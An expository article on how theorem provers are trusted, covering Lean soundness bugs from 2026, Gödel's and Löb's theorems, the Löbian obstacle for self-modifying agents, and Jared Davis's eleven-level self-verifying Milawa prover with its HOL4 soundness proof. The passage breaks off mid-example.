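# Theorem provers that verify themselves: self-verification and proof-producing reflection

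## What a theorem prover trusts, and the limit on proving its own soundness

An interactive theorem prover is a program with which a person builds a formal proof, one detailed enough for a machine to check every step. Provers range from those that only check detail supplied by the person to those that do most of the searching while the person guides them. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, by Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, surveys this range. Well-known provers include HOL4, HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL, ACL2, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Engineers use them to verify critical hardware and software, and mathematicians increasingly use them to check whether long arguments are correct.

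In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, and formulated its results in full in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, also reported Lean-verified proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Few people will read such proofs line by line, so trust in them depends largely on the program that checked them.

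The program that a theorem prover trusts to check its proofs can be wrong. On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The Lean developers' account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the failure to a missing check in Lean itself. Machine Logic's blog post on the episode, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, also mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle "among many other proof assistants".

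### Logic, proof object, checker, kernel

A formal logic has a grammar, which determines which strings of symbols are formulas; axioms; and inference rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. For example, modus ponens derives q from p and p → q. A formula is provable if it can be derived from the axioms by applying the rules finitely many times.

A proof object is the complete record of such a chain. If p and p → q are axioms, a proof object for q has three entries: p (axiom), p → q (axiom), q (modus ponens from the two entries above). Real proof objects can run to many megabytes, but the user writes only a short script of commands, called tactics, along the lines of "argue by induction on n, then simplify". The prover expands the script into elementary steps.

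A proof checker is a program that reads a proof object and accepts or rejects it. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical because the checker only confirms that each entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule.

Provers exploit this difference. Most have a kernel, the small part of the program that alone decides what counts as proved. Bugs elsewhere, whether in the tactics, the search procedures, the user interface or a language model that suggests steps, can at worst stop the prover from finding a proof or lead it to propose one that the kernel rejects. The kernel belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct, without having been proved correct, for a result to hold. Carneiro (2020) points out in *Metamath Zero* that "trusted" code need not be trustworthy, only critical to correctness. A kernel should be small because it has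 to be checked, and so does whatever checks it. Barendregt (2007) argues in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* that this regress can stop only if the last tool in the line has a basic simplicity.

### Two ways to build a trustworthy kernel

One design stores the proof object so that anyone can check it again. In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn devised Automath, a language for writing mathematics fully formally, and the project around it produced the first computer-implemented proof checker. By the definition in Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, a prover meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. Sceptics can write that checker themselves, and then they need to trust only their own program and the logic, as Paulson (2022) observes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*.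 It doesn't matter how the proof was found. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, imagine a solver written as a huge multithreaded C program that runs on a cluster with graphics chips, which is fine if it emits a proof that a simple program can check.

Lean follows this design. Lean (2026), a slide deck from the project, lists nanoda, lean4lean (a checker written in Lean) and nanobruijn alongside the official C++ kernel, and a public site hosts kernels that anyone may submit. In the Collatz affair, Kumar's file had to exploit two unrelated bugs to pass both the official kernel and the old nanoda. It hid a faulty expression in a place that the official kernel never inspected, and nanoda inspected the expression but wrongly accepted it. Getting the file past two checkers was therefore harder than getting it past one. But lean4lean had the same bug as the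 official kernel, because its code for the relevant data types was ported from that kernel. Checkers derived from the same code give less protection than their number suggests.

The other design came from a shortage of memory. In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner had a prover at Stanford named LCF, and its proof objects kept filling the machine, which could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor at Edinburgh, Milner decided to carry out each proof step without recording it and keep only the resulting theorems. Paulson quotes Mike Gordon, the originator of the HOL provers, who compared this to a lecturer at a small blackboard rubbing out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

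A prover that discards its proof steps needs another way to guarantee that they took place. In the LCF design, the kernel defines a data type, usually named thm, and hides its inner structure from the rest of the program. Only the kernel's functions can produce a thm, and each corresponds to an axiom or an inference rule. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes a thm for p → q and a thm for p and returns a thm for q; it fails on any other input. The programming language's type system blocks every other way of making a thm, so a tactic, however complex or badly written, can obtain a theorem only by calling the rules in a legitimate order. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle all work this way. HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml.

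The LCF design leaves no certificate, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. The two designs can be combined by having an LCF-style prover log its steps for another prover to replay, but Davis and Myreen reported in 2015 that such logging did not work well for proofs of tens of thousands of lines of script.

Both designs also require that nothing interfere with the kernel while it runs. Carneiro notes that when a kernel written in C++ shares a process with other code, certain errors anywhere in that process can corrupt the kernel. Patrick Hulin found one bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) fixed it on 22 July. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such programs already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for possibly dishonest proofs. The bug behind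 the false Collatz disproof was more serious because, according to the release note of 28 July, Lean (2026), it worked even against that procedure.

### Three properties to establish

A prover works in some logic, somebody wrote it in some programming language, and a runtime system (the compiler, memory manager and libraries that the language needs) executes it. Davis and Myreen accordingly split the trustworthiness of a prover into three properties:

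Trusting a theorem prover's results means assuming that its logic is sound and consistent, that its source code is faithful to that logic, and that the runtime executes the source code correctly.

A logic is sound if everything it proves is true under its intended meaning. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. A program is faithful to a logic if it accepts only formulas that the logic's rules can prove. Faithfulness and soundness are independent, so a faithful implementation of an unsound logic can prove falsehoods, as can an unfaithful implementation of a sound one.

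For most provers, property A, the soundness of the logic, is the least worrying because they use logics that mathematicians have studied for decades. Davis and Myreen describe the usual soundness proofs as routine and often short enough to check by hand.

The Collatz disproof exploited a failure of Property B. When Lean's kernel processes a "nested" data type, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees, it generates an auxiliary type. This auxiliary type omitted parameters that the data type declared but never used, so the kernel did not check them. An ill-formed expression in place of such a parameter was enough to derive a contradiction, from which any formula can be proved. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of falsehood on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. They judged the problem to be an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's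 underlying theory.

Property C is the one prover developers have mostly taken on faith. By Davis and Myreen's rough count, an LCF-style prover has at most a few thousand lines of code that matter for soundness, while the source code of an OCaml or Common Lisp system takes up 15 to 50 megabytes and also needs a C compiler. Two faults from 2026 were in this underlying code. The security firm Trail of Bits found one of them in a low-level function that extracts substrings. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean 4.33.1 shows its blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was outside the kernel. Lean allows a proof to rest on the result of running compiled code, and such a proof inherits any mismatch between the compiled function and its mathematical definition.

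The other fault was in the runtime's C code for reading files. According to the blog post *who watches the watchers*, a request for an enormous number of bytes made a size calculation overflow, so the runtime allocated a 23-byte buffer and then read far more data into it. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. Theorems about a program's Lean source do not cover the runtime. For example, an AI system has converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but the runtime remains in the trusted base for that result.

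Some sources of error fall outside all three properties. The physical machine may not behave as its manual describes. More commonly, the formal statement may not express what its author meant. Paulson regards wrong definitions and theorem statements as the most important remaining risk. He singles out computer security, where he thinks researchers have often formalised protocols in a dubious way that favoured the result they wanted.

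### Why a system cannot prove itself sound

Provers verify programs and are themselves programs, so it is natural to try to prove A, B and C with machine-checked proofs. For property A, the choice of which logic to use for the proof is awkward, because two theorems stand in the way of using the prover's own logic.

Let T be a consistent formal system whose axioms a program can list and which contains enough arithmetic to reason about finite strings of symbols. Formulas and proofs are finite strings, so formulas of T can describe T's own proofs. T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ, ⌜φ⌝ is the formula φ treated as a piece of syntax, and ⊥ is a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1. Prov(⌜φ⌝) is the formula of T expressing that φ has a T-proof, so the formula ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝) expresses that T is consistent.

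Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols:

T ⊬ ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that this limit concerns provability in T itself. Another system may well prove that T is consistent.

Löb's theorem generalises the point from ⊥ to every formula. The logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 what becomes of a sentence that asserts its own provability, and Martin Löb's answer was that T proves such a sentence. The reason is that T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for those φ that it already proves outright:

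if T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the history of Löb's theorem, which follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem by a short argument. Suppose T does not prove φ. Then T with ¬φ added as an axiom is consistent. If T proved Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, the enlarged system would prove ¬Prov(⌜φ⌝), meaning that φ has no T-proof. This amounts to proving the enlarged system consistent, because T and ¬φ are inconsistent exactly when T proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system can prove its own consistency, so T does not prove Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ.

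A statement of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", asserted inside a formal system, is a reflection principle. A system that could vouch for its own soundness would have to prove it for every φ. It cannot:

1. Suppose T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every formula φ.
2. Take φ to be ⊥. Then T ⊢ Prov(⌜⊥⌝) → ⊥, which is just another way of writing T ⊢ ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝).
3. So T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem T is inconsistent.

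None of this casts doubt on the reflection principle as a truth about T. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves only true things about them, so each instance of its reflection principle is true. Peano arithmetic just cannot prove most of those instances. (Nor would a proof of its own consistency be much comfort, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and a buggy prover can "prove" itself correct in the same way.)

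A stronger system can prove T sound. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish two copies of one logic. They carry out the proof in the outer logic, and the proof is about the inner logic, which is a formal copy. They add to the outer logic an assumption that a very large infinite set exists, and use it to prove that what the inner logic proves is true. They remark that the arrangement is asymmetric, because the inner logic lacks the extra assumption and so cannot carry out the same proof.

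Property B escapes the theorems altogether. Let Accepts(p, ⌜φ⌝) express that a certain checker program, given the proof object p, accepts it as a proof of φ. Faithfulness is then the claim that, for all p and φ,

Accepts(p, ⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜φ⌝).

The right-hand side refers to φ as a formula and does not assert that φ is true. The claim relates a program's behaviour to the rules of a logic, so neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's prevents T from proving it, even where the program is a checker for T. They don't prevent T from proving property C either, since it relates source code to what a machine does. Davis and Myreen treat property B as "not any different from any other software verification problem". However, T cannot in general prove that Prov(⌜φ⌝) implies φ.

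### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts only on proof needs that further step if it wants to hand its work to a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* and named it the Löbian obstacle. They refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. The paper considers an AI system that approves the construction of agents very like itself, which approve further such agents in turn, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor.

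Suppose an agent controls the valve of a dam and acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It could build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. Building the successor is an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that the successor will do nothing unsafe. Suppose also that opening the valve would flood a town, and that T proves opening it is unsafe (T ⊢ ¬Safe(open)). The agent can then reason as follows.

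1. The successor opens the valve only if it has found a T-proof that opening is safe. So if it opens the valve, Prov(⌜Safe(open)⌝) holds.
2. To conclude that the successor will leave the valve shut, the agent wants the implication Prov(⌜Safe(open)⌝) → Safe(open). Since T refutes Safe(open), the implication would show that no such proof exists.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves that implication only if T ⊢ Safe(open). But T also proves the opposite, so T would be inconsistent.

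The agent is thus certain that opening the valve is unsafe and that its successor has the same standards. It still cannot rule out that the successor will find a "proof" that opening the valve is safe, because ruling that out would amount to proving T consistent.

There are ways around this in particular cases. If the successor's program is simple enough, the agent can work out in advance everything it will do. But the usual reason for building a successor is that it will think of things its builder has not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that a theory of trust must work even when the one who trusts cannot predict what the other will do. The agent could also approve a successor that uses a weaker system whose soundness T proves, but that successor could then approve only a still weaker one, so the system would get weaker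 with every generation.

The obstacle applies to agents that require proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch results in which agents that maximise expected utility have no incentive to modify themselves. They present these results as preliminary, and some of the assumptions are strong. They concede that in one theorem the agent trusts itself only because of an unjustifiable assumption that its own decisions are good. Amin, by contrast, proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that programs able to modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification, as a way to organise self-improving systems.

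Some theorem provers can replace their kernel with a faster one after the old kernel checks a proof about the new one. It matters a great deal which formula the designers require that proof to establish. The formula can state that whatever the new kernel accepts is provable by the old rules, or that whatever it accepts is true.

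## Milawa: a proof checker that replaces itself step by step

Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa as a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. Users can replace its proof checker with a more powerful one, but they must first prove that the original rules can prove anything the new checker accepts. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), Davis compares having a prover verify itself to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" So although Milawa finds the proof that it is correct, a separate program checks that proof, and this program is small enough for people to check by reading it.

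### Running a procedure instead of recording its steps

Suppose two sums have the same thousand terms in different orders. Proving them equal using only the rules a + b = b + a and a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c can take thousands of steps. A short program could sort the terms of both sums and compare them almost instantly, but its answer would not be a proof object.

Around 1980 Robert Boyer and J Moore, who wrote the prover NQTHM, found a way to use such programs safely. They called the programs metafunctions. The idea is to prove one theorem about the sorting program and from then on just run it. Davis describes the method in five steps:

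1. Choose a way to represent terms, such as sums, as data.
2. Define a function meaning(t, env), which gives the value of the represented term t when the list env supplies values for its variables.
3. Write the program f that simplifies represented terms, for example by sorting them.
4. Prove that meaning(f(t), env) = meaning(t, env) for every t and env.
5. Let the prover run f in later proofs and treat its output as equal to its input.

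ACL2, the successor to NQTHM, also has metafunctions. They suit self-contained jobs like sorting a sum, but extending the approach to a whole prover is hard. ACL2's simplifier carries out much of a typical proof, but it is not a function in ACL2's logic, so users cannot state or prove theorems about its behavior. Davis saw little hope of moving large parts of ACL2 into metafunctions one at a time. He also lists soundness errors in the handling of metafunctions or their rules that were fixed in ACL2 in 2000, 2006 and 2007.

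Researchers call this practice reflection. It gives shorter proofs of theorems that were already provable and adds no new theorems, unlike adding the reflection principle "if φ is provable, then φ" to a system. In 1995 John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, surveyed the field in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*. He found no case in which reflection had made an infeasible proof feasible, and thought that nobody had shown LCF-style proving to be too slow. Milawa allows a test of this view because Davis built some of the same proofs with and without reflection and measured them.

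### The logic

Milawa's logic is a simplified version of ACL2's and is also a programming language. Its objects are natural numbers, symbols such as foo, and ordered pairs of objects, which Lisp programmers call conses. A list is a chain of pairs that ends in the symbol nil. Nil also represents false, and every other object counts as true. The logic has twelve primitive functions, including addition, equality, if-then-else, and functions for making pairs and taking them apart.

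The functions have no types, and each returns a value for every input. Adding a symbol to a number is the same as adding zero, and the first component of a number is nil. This makes it easy to handle formulas and proofs as data, because a formula is a nested list and any function can take it as an argument. Davis and Myreen consider this a natural starting point for reflective provers.

A formula is an equation between terms, the negation of a formula, or two formulas joined by "or". So A → B is written ¬A ∨ B. There are no quantifiers, and a formula with variables is a claim about all their values. For example, x + y = y + x means that addition is commutative for all objects. Davis took five rules for "not" and "or" from Joseph Shoenfield's 1967 logic textbook. The other rules cover substitution, equality, calculation with constants (3 + 5 = 8) and induction.

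Users can extend the logic by defining recursive functions, but they must prove that each one terminates. Otherwise someone could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), which contradicts the theorem that no a equals 1 + a. To prove termination, the user supplies a measure, an expression whose value decreases with every recursive call.

The value of a measure is an ordinal. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω² and ω^ω. Milawa's ordinals go up to ε0, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so a function whose measure always decreases must stop. Ordinals cover cases that natural numbers don't, such as a function with two counters, m and n, that on some calls lowers m by one and resets n to an arbitrarily large number, and on all others lowers n. The values of m and n don't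 determine how many calls are left, but the ordinal ω·m + n decreases every time. Milawa's induction rule uses the same ordinals. To prove a formula for all inputs, it is enough to prove it for each input assuming it holds for inputs with a smaller measure.

### The first checker and the four commands

Milawa's kernel is a 1,700-line Lisp program. Its first 800 lines define a function called logic.proofp, which takes an alleged proof, the current axioms, the theorems proved so far, and a table of how many arguments each known function takes. It returns true or false.

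A proof is a tree. Each node names a rule, states a conclusion, and contains the proofs of the rule's premises plus any extra information the rule needs. Each rule has a small test. For instance, the rule "expansion" derives A ∨ B from B. Its test checks that the node has exactly one subproof, that the conclusion is an "or" formula whose right half is what the subproof proves, and that the left half is well formed. The function logic.proofp, which Davis calls the Level 1 checker, applies the appropriate test to every node.

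The rest of the kernel processes four commands:

- verify takes a formula and a proof of it. If the current checker accepts the proof, the kernel adds the formula to the list of theorems.
- def introduces a recursive function. If the current checker accepts the termination proofs, the kernel adds the definition to the axioms.
- witness introduces a function that picks out an object with a given property, if there is one.
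- switch replaces the current checker.

If a command does not meet the requirements, the kernel stops with an error. The kernel has no facilities for finding proofs. Users find them in a separate, untrusted interface, where they can skip proofs and add axioms.

### How the switch works

To install a new checker, the user goes through these steps:

1. The user defines a function, say new-proofp, with the def command. It takes the same four arguments as logic.proofp. The kernel adds the definition to the axioms and also compiles it into executable code.
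2. The user proves a formula about new-proofp called the fidelity claim and submits the proof with verify. The current checker checks it.
3. The user gives the command switch new-proofp. The kernel writes out the fidelity claim for that name and looks for it in the list of theorems. If it is there, new-proofp becomes the current checker.
4. From then on the kernel runs new-proofp on every proof it receives.

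Let Γ stand for the axioms, theorems and table of functions that a checker takes along with the proof. Leaving out some conditions on the form of x, the fidelity claim is that for all x and Γ,

new-proofp(x, Γ) → ∃p [ logic.proofp(p, Γ) ∧ conclusion(p) = conclusion(x) ].

The claim is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof x of a formula, there is a fully detailed proof p of the same formula that the original checker accepts. No one has to produce p. A checker that rejects everything also satisfies the claim, and Davis and Myreen note that switching to it would be safe but useless. Gödel's theorem does not block the switch because the claim concludes that the formula is provable, not that it is true.

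Milawa's logic has no "there exists", so Davis expresses it with a witness function. The witness command introduces a function w with one axiom: if any object p is a proof of φ from Γ, then w(φ, Γ) is such a proof. The definition of "provable" is then

provable(φ, Γ) = [ logic.proofp accepts w(φ, Γ), and its conclusion is φ ].

If φ has a proof, the axiom guarantees that w(φ, Γ) is a proof of φ, so provable(φ, Γ) is true. If φ has no proof, w(φ, Γ) can be anything except a proof of φ, so provable(φ, Γ) is false. The fidelity claim, written in Milawa's own syntax without quantifiers, is that either x is not a well-formed proof structure, or new-proofp rejects it, or its conclusion is provable.

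A theorem about new-proofp concerns the mathematical function that its definition describes, but the kernel runs compiled code. If the two differed, the theorem would not apply to the program that checks proofs. Several features of Milawa keep the two in agreement. The objects of the logic are exactly the data that the kernel's Lisp functions work on. The kernel records each definition it compiles and rejects any different definition of an existing function. Davis's first version ran on ordinary Lisp systems, which also have negative numbers and circular lists, so it checked that each input was an object of the logic. It also needed its own versions of some basic operations because, for example, taking the first component of a number is an error in Common Lisp but gives nil in the logic.

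Witness functions are the exception, because the axiom for w gives no method for finding a proof. The kernel compiles these functions to code that stops with an error. This is safe because a checker that crashes has not accepted anything.

### One rule, from two steps to one

Davis calls the second checker Level 2. One of the rules it adds to the primitive ones is that B ∨ A follows from A ∨ B. Milawa's logic has no such rule, but it can do the same job in two steps. One rule, the propositional schema, gives ¬A ∨ A for any A. Another, cut, derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. So:

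1. A ∨ B (given)
2. ¬A ∨ A (propositional schema)
3. B ∨ A (cut on 1 and 2, with A in the place of C)

Davis turns this derivation into a function, which he calls a builder. It takes a proof x of A ∨ B and returns a longer proof:

commute(x) = cut(x, schema(A)).

Here cut and schema are themselves builders, which make a single node each. HOL Light has similar functions, but they are OCaml programs, and the logic cannot refer to them. Milawa's builders are functions in the logic, so it is possible to prove theorems about them. Davis proves three about each builder. For commute, they apply when the conclusion of x has the form A ∨ B:

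- Well typed: if x is a proof structure, so is commute(x).
- Relevant: the conclusion of commute(x) is B ∨ A.
- Faithful: if logic.proofp accepts x, it accepts commute(x).

The second theorem is easy to prove from the corresponding theorems about cut and schema. The conclusion of a cut is the right half of its first premise joined to the right half of its second. Here the premises are A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ A, so the conclusion is B ∨ A. Only the theorems about single-node builders depend on the proof checker's code. Later ones, like this one, are proved from theorems about smaller builders, so a builder that produces thousands of steps is no harder to use in a later proof than one that produces two.

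The Level 2 checker accepts commutativity as a single step. It checks that the node has one subproof, that both conclusions are "or" formulas, and that they have the same halves in opposite order. To justify this test, suppose it accepts a node with conclusion B ∨ A and that the subproof's conclusion, A ∨ B, is provable. Then A ∨ B has a Level 1 proof p, and by the theorems above, logic.proofp accepts commute(p) as a proof of B ∨ A, so B ∨ A is provable. The same argument works for each of the other new rules. By induction over the tree, if Level 2 accepts a whole proof, its conclusion is provable at Level 1, which is the fidelity claim.

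The saving for commutativity is small, from two steps to one. Regrouping (A ∨ B) ∨ C into A ∨ (B ∨ C) takes eight primitive steps, and a variant that moves brackets inside a larger "or" formula takes 126.

### Why there are eleven levels

Davis originally planned to prove the entire prover faithful in one very long Level 1 proof, with no intermediate levels. He first worked out in ACL2 why all of Milawa's proof methods were correct, which took about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas. This was only a sketch, and the final result does not depend on ACL2 being right. He then redid the proof in Milawa's interface, almost lemma for lemma. Every method had a builder that could write out its work in primitive steps, so the interface could in principle produce the Level 1 proof, but it was far too large for Davis's computers.

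The Level 1 proof that Level 2 is faithful was small enough to be practical. Davis had seriously doubted that it would be, and he regarded it as a landmark in the project. The proof involves 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB. About 80% of the definitions and theorems are general ones about lists, arithmetic, formulas and proofs, which the later levels also use.

Level 2 allowed shorter proofs, but a Level 2 proof that the entire prover was faithful was still too large. So Davis used Level 2 to verify a somewhat stronger Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. Each level had to shorten proofs as much as possible while being simple enough for the level below to verify. To choose the rules, Davis measured which tactics added most to the size of proofs and looked for the small operations those tactics relied on.

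The guarantee does not weaken from one level to the next, because every level's fidelity claim refers to logic.proofp and not to the level just below. When Level 2 accepts a proof of Level 3's claim, Level 2's fidelity guarantees that a Level 1 proof of that claim exists, although nobody has written it out. This reasoning assumes that Milawa's logic is sound, since an unsound logic could prove that a Level 1 proof exists when there is none. Davis argues for the logic's soundness with an ordinary proof on paper.

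Much of the work in the upper levels concerns Milawa's rewriter, the procedure that simplifies a formula by replacing parts of it according to equations already proved. Davis wrote it in two versions. The slow version keeps a log, which a builder can turn into a Level 1 proof. The fast version keeps no log, so Davis proved that it always gives the same result as the slow one. At Level 8 a log counts as a proof step. From Level 9 the checker runs the fast version itself. At Level 11 a single step can be a sequence of tactics, and Davis and Myreen say that this "proof checker" is really a theorem prover.

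Davis compared the levels by having the interface build a proof of the same theorem for each. Milawa's evaluator computes the values of expressions, such as 120 for the factorial of 5, and has a builder that produces proofs of equations such as "factorial of 5 = 120". The theorem is that logic.proofp accepts whatever this builder produces, given suitable inputs. The table gives the size of each proof in millions of conses, the pairs that make up all data in Milawa.

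| Level | What the level adds | Size (million conses) | Time to build (seconds) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The primitive rules | not completed | not completed | not completed |
| 2 | Shortcuts for "not" and "or" | 8,289 | 6,238 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 2,879 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for simplifying goals | 1,117 | 2,279 | 2,816 |
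| 5 | Logs of reasoning from assumed equalities | 1,049 | 2,157 | 3,120 |
| 6 | The core of case splitting | 426 | 1,482 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Case splitting as a single step | 222 | 768 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Logs of the rewriter | 171 | 691 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Running the rewriter with unconditional equations | 129 | 167 | 440 |
| 10 | Running it with equations that have conditions | 58 | 65 | 457 |
| 11 | Sequences of any tactics | 27 | 8 | 163 |

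The Level 1 proof had passed 25 billion conses when the computer ran out of its 32 GB of memory. Davis and Myreen say this failure happened with more than 25 GB allocated. The figures in the table overstate a proof's memory use because they count a repeated part each time it occurs, although the computer needs to store it only once.

The proof took nearly nine hours to check at Level 2 and under three minutes at Level 11. Checking took longer at Level 5 than at Level 4, however, even though the proof was slightly smaller. How much a level helps depends on the theorem. For example, a proof that consists mostly of rewriting gains little from better case splitting.

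The chain contains 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and its proof files take up 8.4 GB. The proofs that justify Level 10 make up nearly half of the total size, measured in conses, and one lemma about the fast rewriter accounts for about 15% of the total. The main programming and proving work took Davis about two and a half years.

### Testing Harrison's doubt

The evaluator proof looks like the case that Harrison could not find, because Davis could build it with the Level 2 shortcuts but not with primitive steps alone. The proof that the entire prover is faithful is a larger example, since Davis could complete it only by going through the levels.

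However, Harrison was comparing reflection with LCF-style proving, and Milawa at Level 1 is not an LCF-style prover. It has to store every step of a proof, and the evaluator proof failed for lack of memory, which the LCF design was invented to save. Davis and Myreen acknowledge this advantage of LCF-style provers and add that proofs in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light, would probably be much shorter than the ones logic.proofp accepts.

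Some of the difficulty also came from Milawa's rules. Davis later thought it was a mistake to copy Shoenfield's system, in which every step has to keep track of the exact shape of a formula. As a result, many rules need a second version for use inside a larger "or" formula, like the one that takes 126 steps. Better proofs sometimes saved as much as reflection did. One attempt to verify the case-splitting algorithm for Level 6 produced a proof of 78 billion conses, which shrank to 0.76 billion after Davis hid a troublesome case distinction inside its own function.

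The proofs that became feasible were also all about Milawa. They exist to justify its shortcuts, so someone using HOL Light to verify a chip would not need them. The files for ordinary users of Level 11 contained only 28 simple theorems, mostly about multiplication. Davis's dissertation does not report a theorem about anything else that a reflective prover could manage and an LCF-style prover could not. Such a theorem would be stronger evidence against Harrison.

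Milawa shows that reflection can make a proof feasible for a checker that stores its proofs in full. I don't think it settles the comparison with LCF-style provers.

The case for speed is better. Davis also measured a theorem about logical equivalence that could be checked at every level, which took 11,440 seconds at Level 1 and 12.6 seconds at Level 11, about 900 times less. He also cites some evidence from Isabelle/HOL, an LCF-style prover, in which Amine Chaieb and Tobias Nipkow verified a decision procedure for a fragment of arithmetic and reported that it ran 200 times faster than an equivalent tactic.

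### What was left to trust

If the chain of fidelity proofs is right, anyone who trusts the kernel can trust Level 11. But in 2009 the kernel ran on ordinary Lisp systems, and a bug in one of these could make it accept an invalid proof. Davis tried to reduce this risk by checking all the proofs on several computers with different Lisp systems. Of the eighteen combinations he reports, eleven checked every proof, taking from 19 hours to 13 days. Two ran out of memory, and five failed in other ways, such as by crashing. No combination rejected a proof as invalid.

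That is reassuring about the proofs, but the crashes show that these Lisp systems had faults. Davis and Myreen later replaced them with Jitawa, a Lisp runtime verified in HOL4, and used HOL4 to prove the kernel sound.

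## Proving Milawa's kernel sound down to machine code

Every level of Milawa depends on the kernel that checked the first switch to a new proof checker, and no proof inside Milawa can establish that this kernel is correct. Davis and Myreen therefore used HOL4, whose higher-order logic is considerably stronger than Milawa's logic and can prove it sound without any extra axiom. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel is faithful to it and that the runtime executes the kernel correctly, then combined these results into one theorem about x86 machine code.

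### What it means for a Milawa formula to be true

Soundness is a claim about truth, so the HOL4 proof first requires a definition of truth for Milawa's formulas, which HOL4 represents as data. A formula's truth depends on an assignment of an object (a number, symbol or pair) to each variable. An equation is true if both sides have the same value under the assignment, and "not" and "or" have their usual meanings. A formula is valid if it is well formed and true under every assignment.

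User-defined functions make this harder, because the meaning of a formula then depends on what those functions do. The formalisation records them in a context π, which contains each function's parameter names, its syntactic definition, and its interpretation, which is a HOL4 function on Milawa's objects. Whether a formula is true depends on the interpretations, but Milawa's rules can use only the syntax. A context is well formed if each interpretation satisfies the equation in the function's definition. The interpretation of a witness function must return an object with the required property whenever one exists.

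Let ⊢π φ mean that Milawa's rules can derive φ in the context π, and let ⊨π φ mean that φ is valid in π. The soundness theorem is that, for all π and φ,

if π is well formed and ⊢π φ, then ⊨π φ.

### Thirteen rules, one of them hard

Milawa's logic has 56 axioms and 13 inference rules. The proof shows that the axioms are valid and that each rule, applied to valid premises, gives a valid conclusion. Most cases are easy. For example, the cut rule derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. Under any assignment, if A is true, the second premise makes C true, and if A is false, the first premise makes B true.

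The induction rule, which lets the proof for one input assume the formula for inputs with smaller measures, took the most work to prove sound. Suppose the rule's premises are valid but the formula is false for some input. Among the inputs for which it is false, pick one with the smallest measure. The formula holds for every input with a smaller measure, so by the premises it holds for this one too, which is a contradiction.

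The step "pick one with the smallest measure" is valid only if the ordinals below ε0 contain no infinite descending sequence. Matt Kaufmann and Konrad Slind had already proved this in HOL4, and the rest of the case follows almost directly from their result.

Consistency is a corollary. The formula T = NIL ("true equals false") is not valid, so no combination of Milawa's rules can derive it.

### New definitions

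Each function a user defines adds an axiom. If that axiom were something like f(x) = 1 + f(x), the soundness proof would no longer apply, because no context that contains it is well formed. Davis and Myreen therefore had to show that a suitable interpretation of the function exists whenever the user has proved Milawa's termination conditions. They treated the definition as a program, showed that the termination conditions ensure every evaluation ends with a value, and interpreted the function as returning that value.

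Nested recursive calls gave them a surprise. Consider

f(0, k) = k, and for n > 0, f(n, k) = f(n − 1, f(n − 1, k + 1)).

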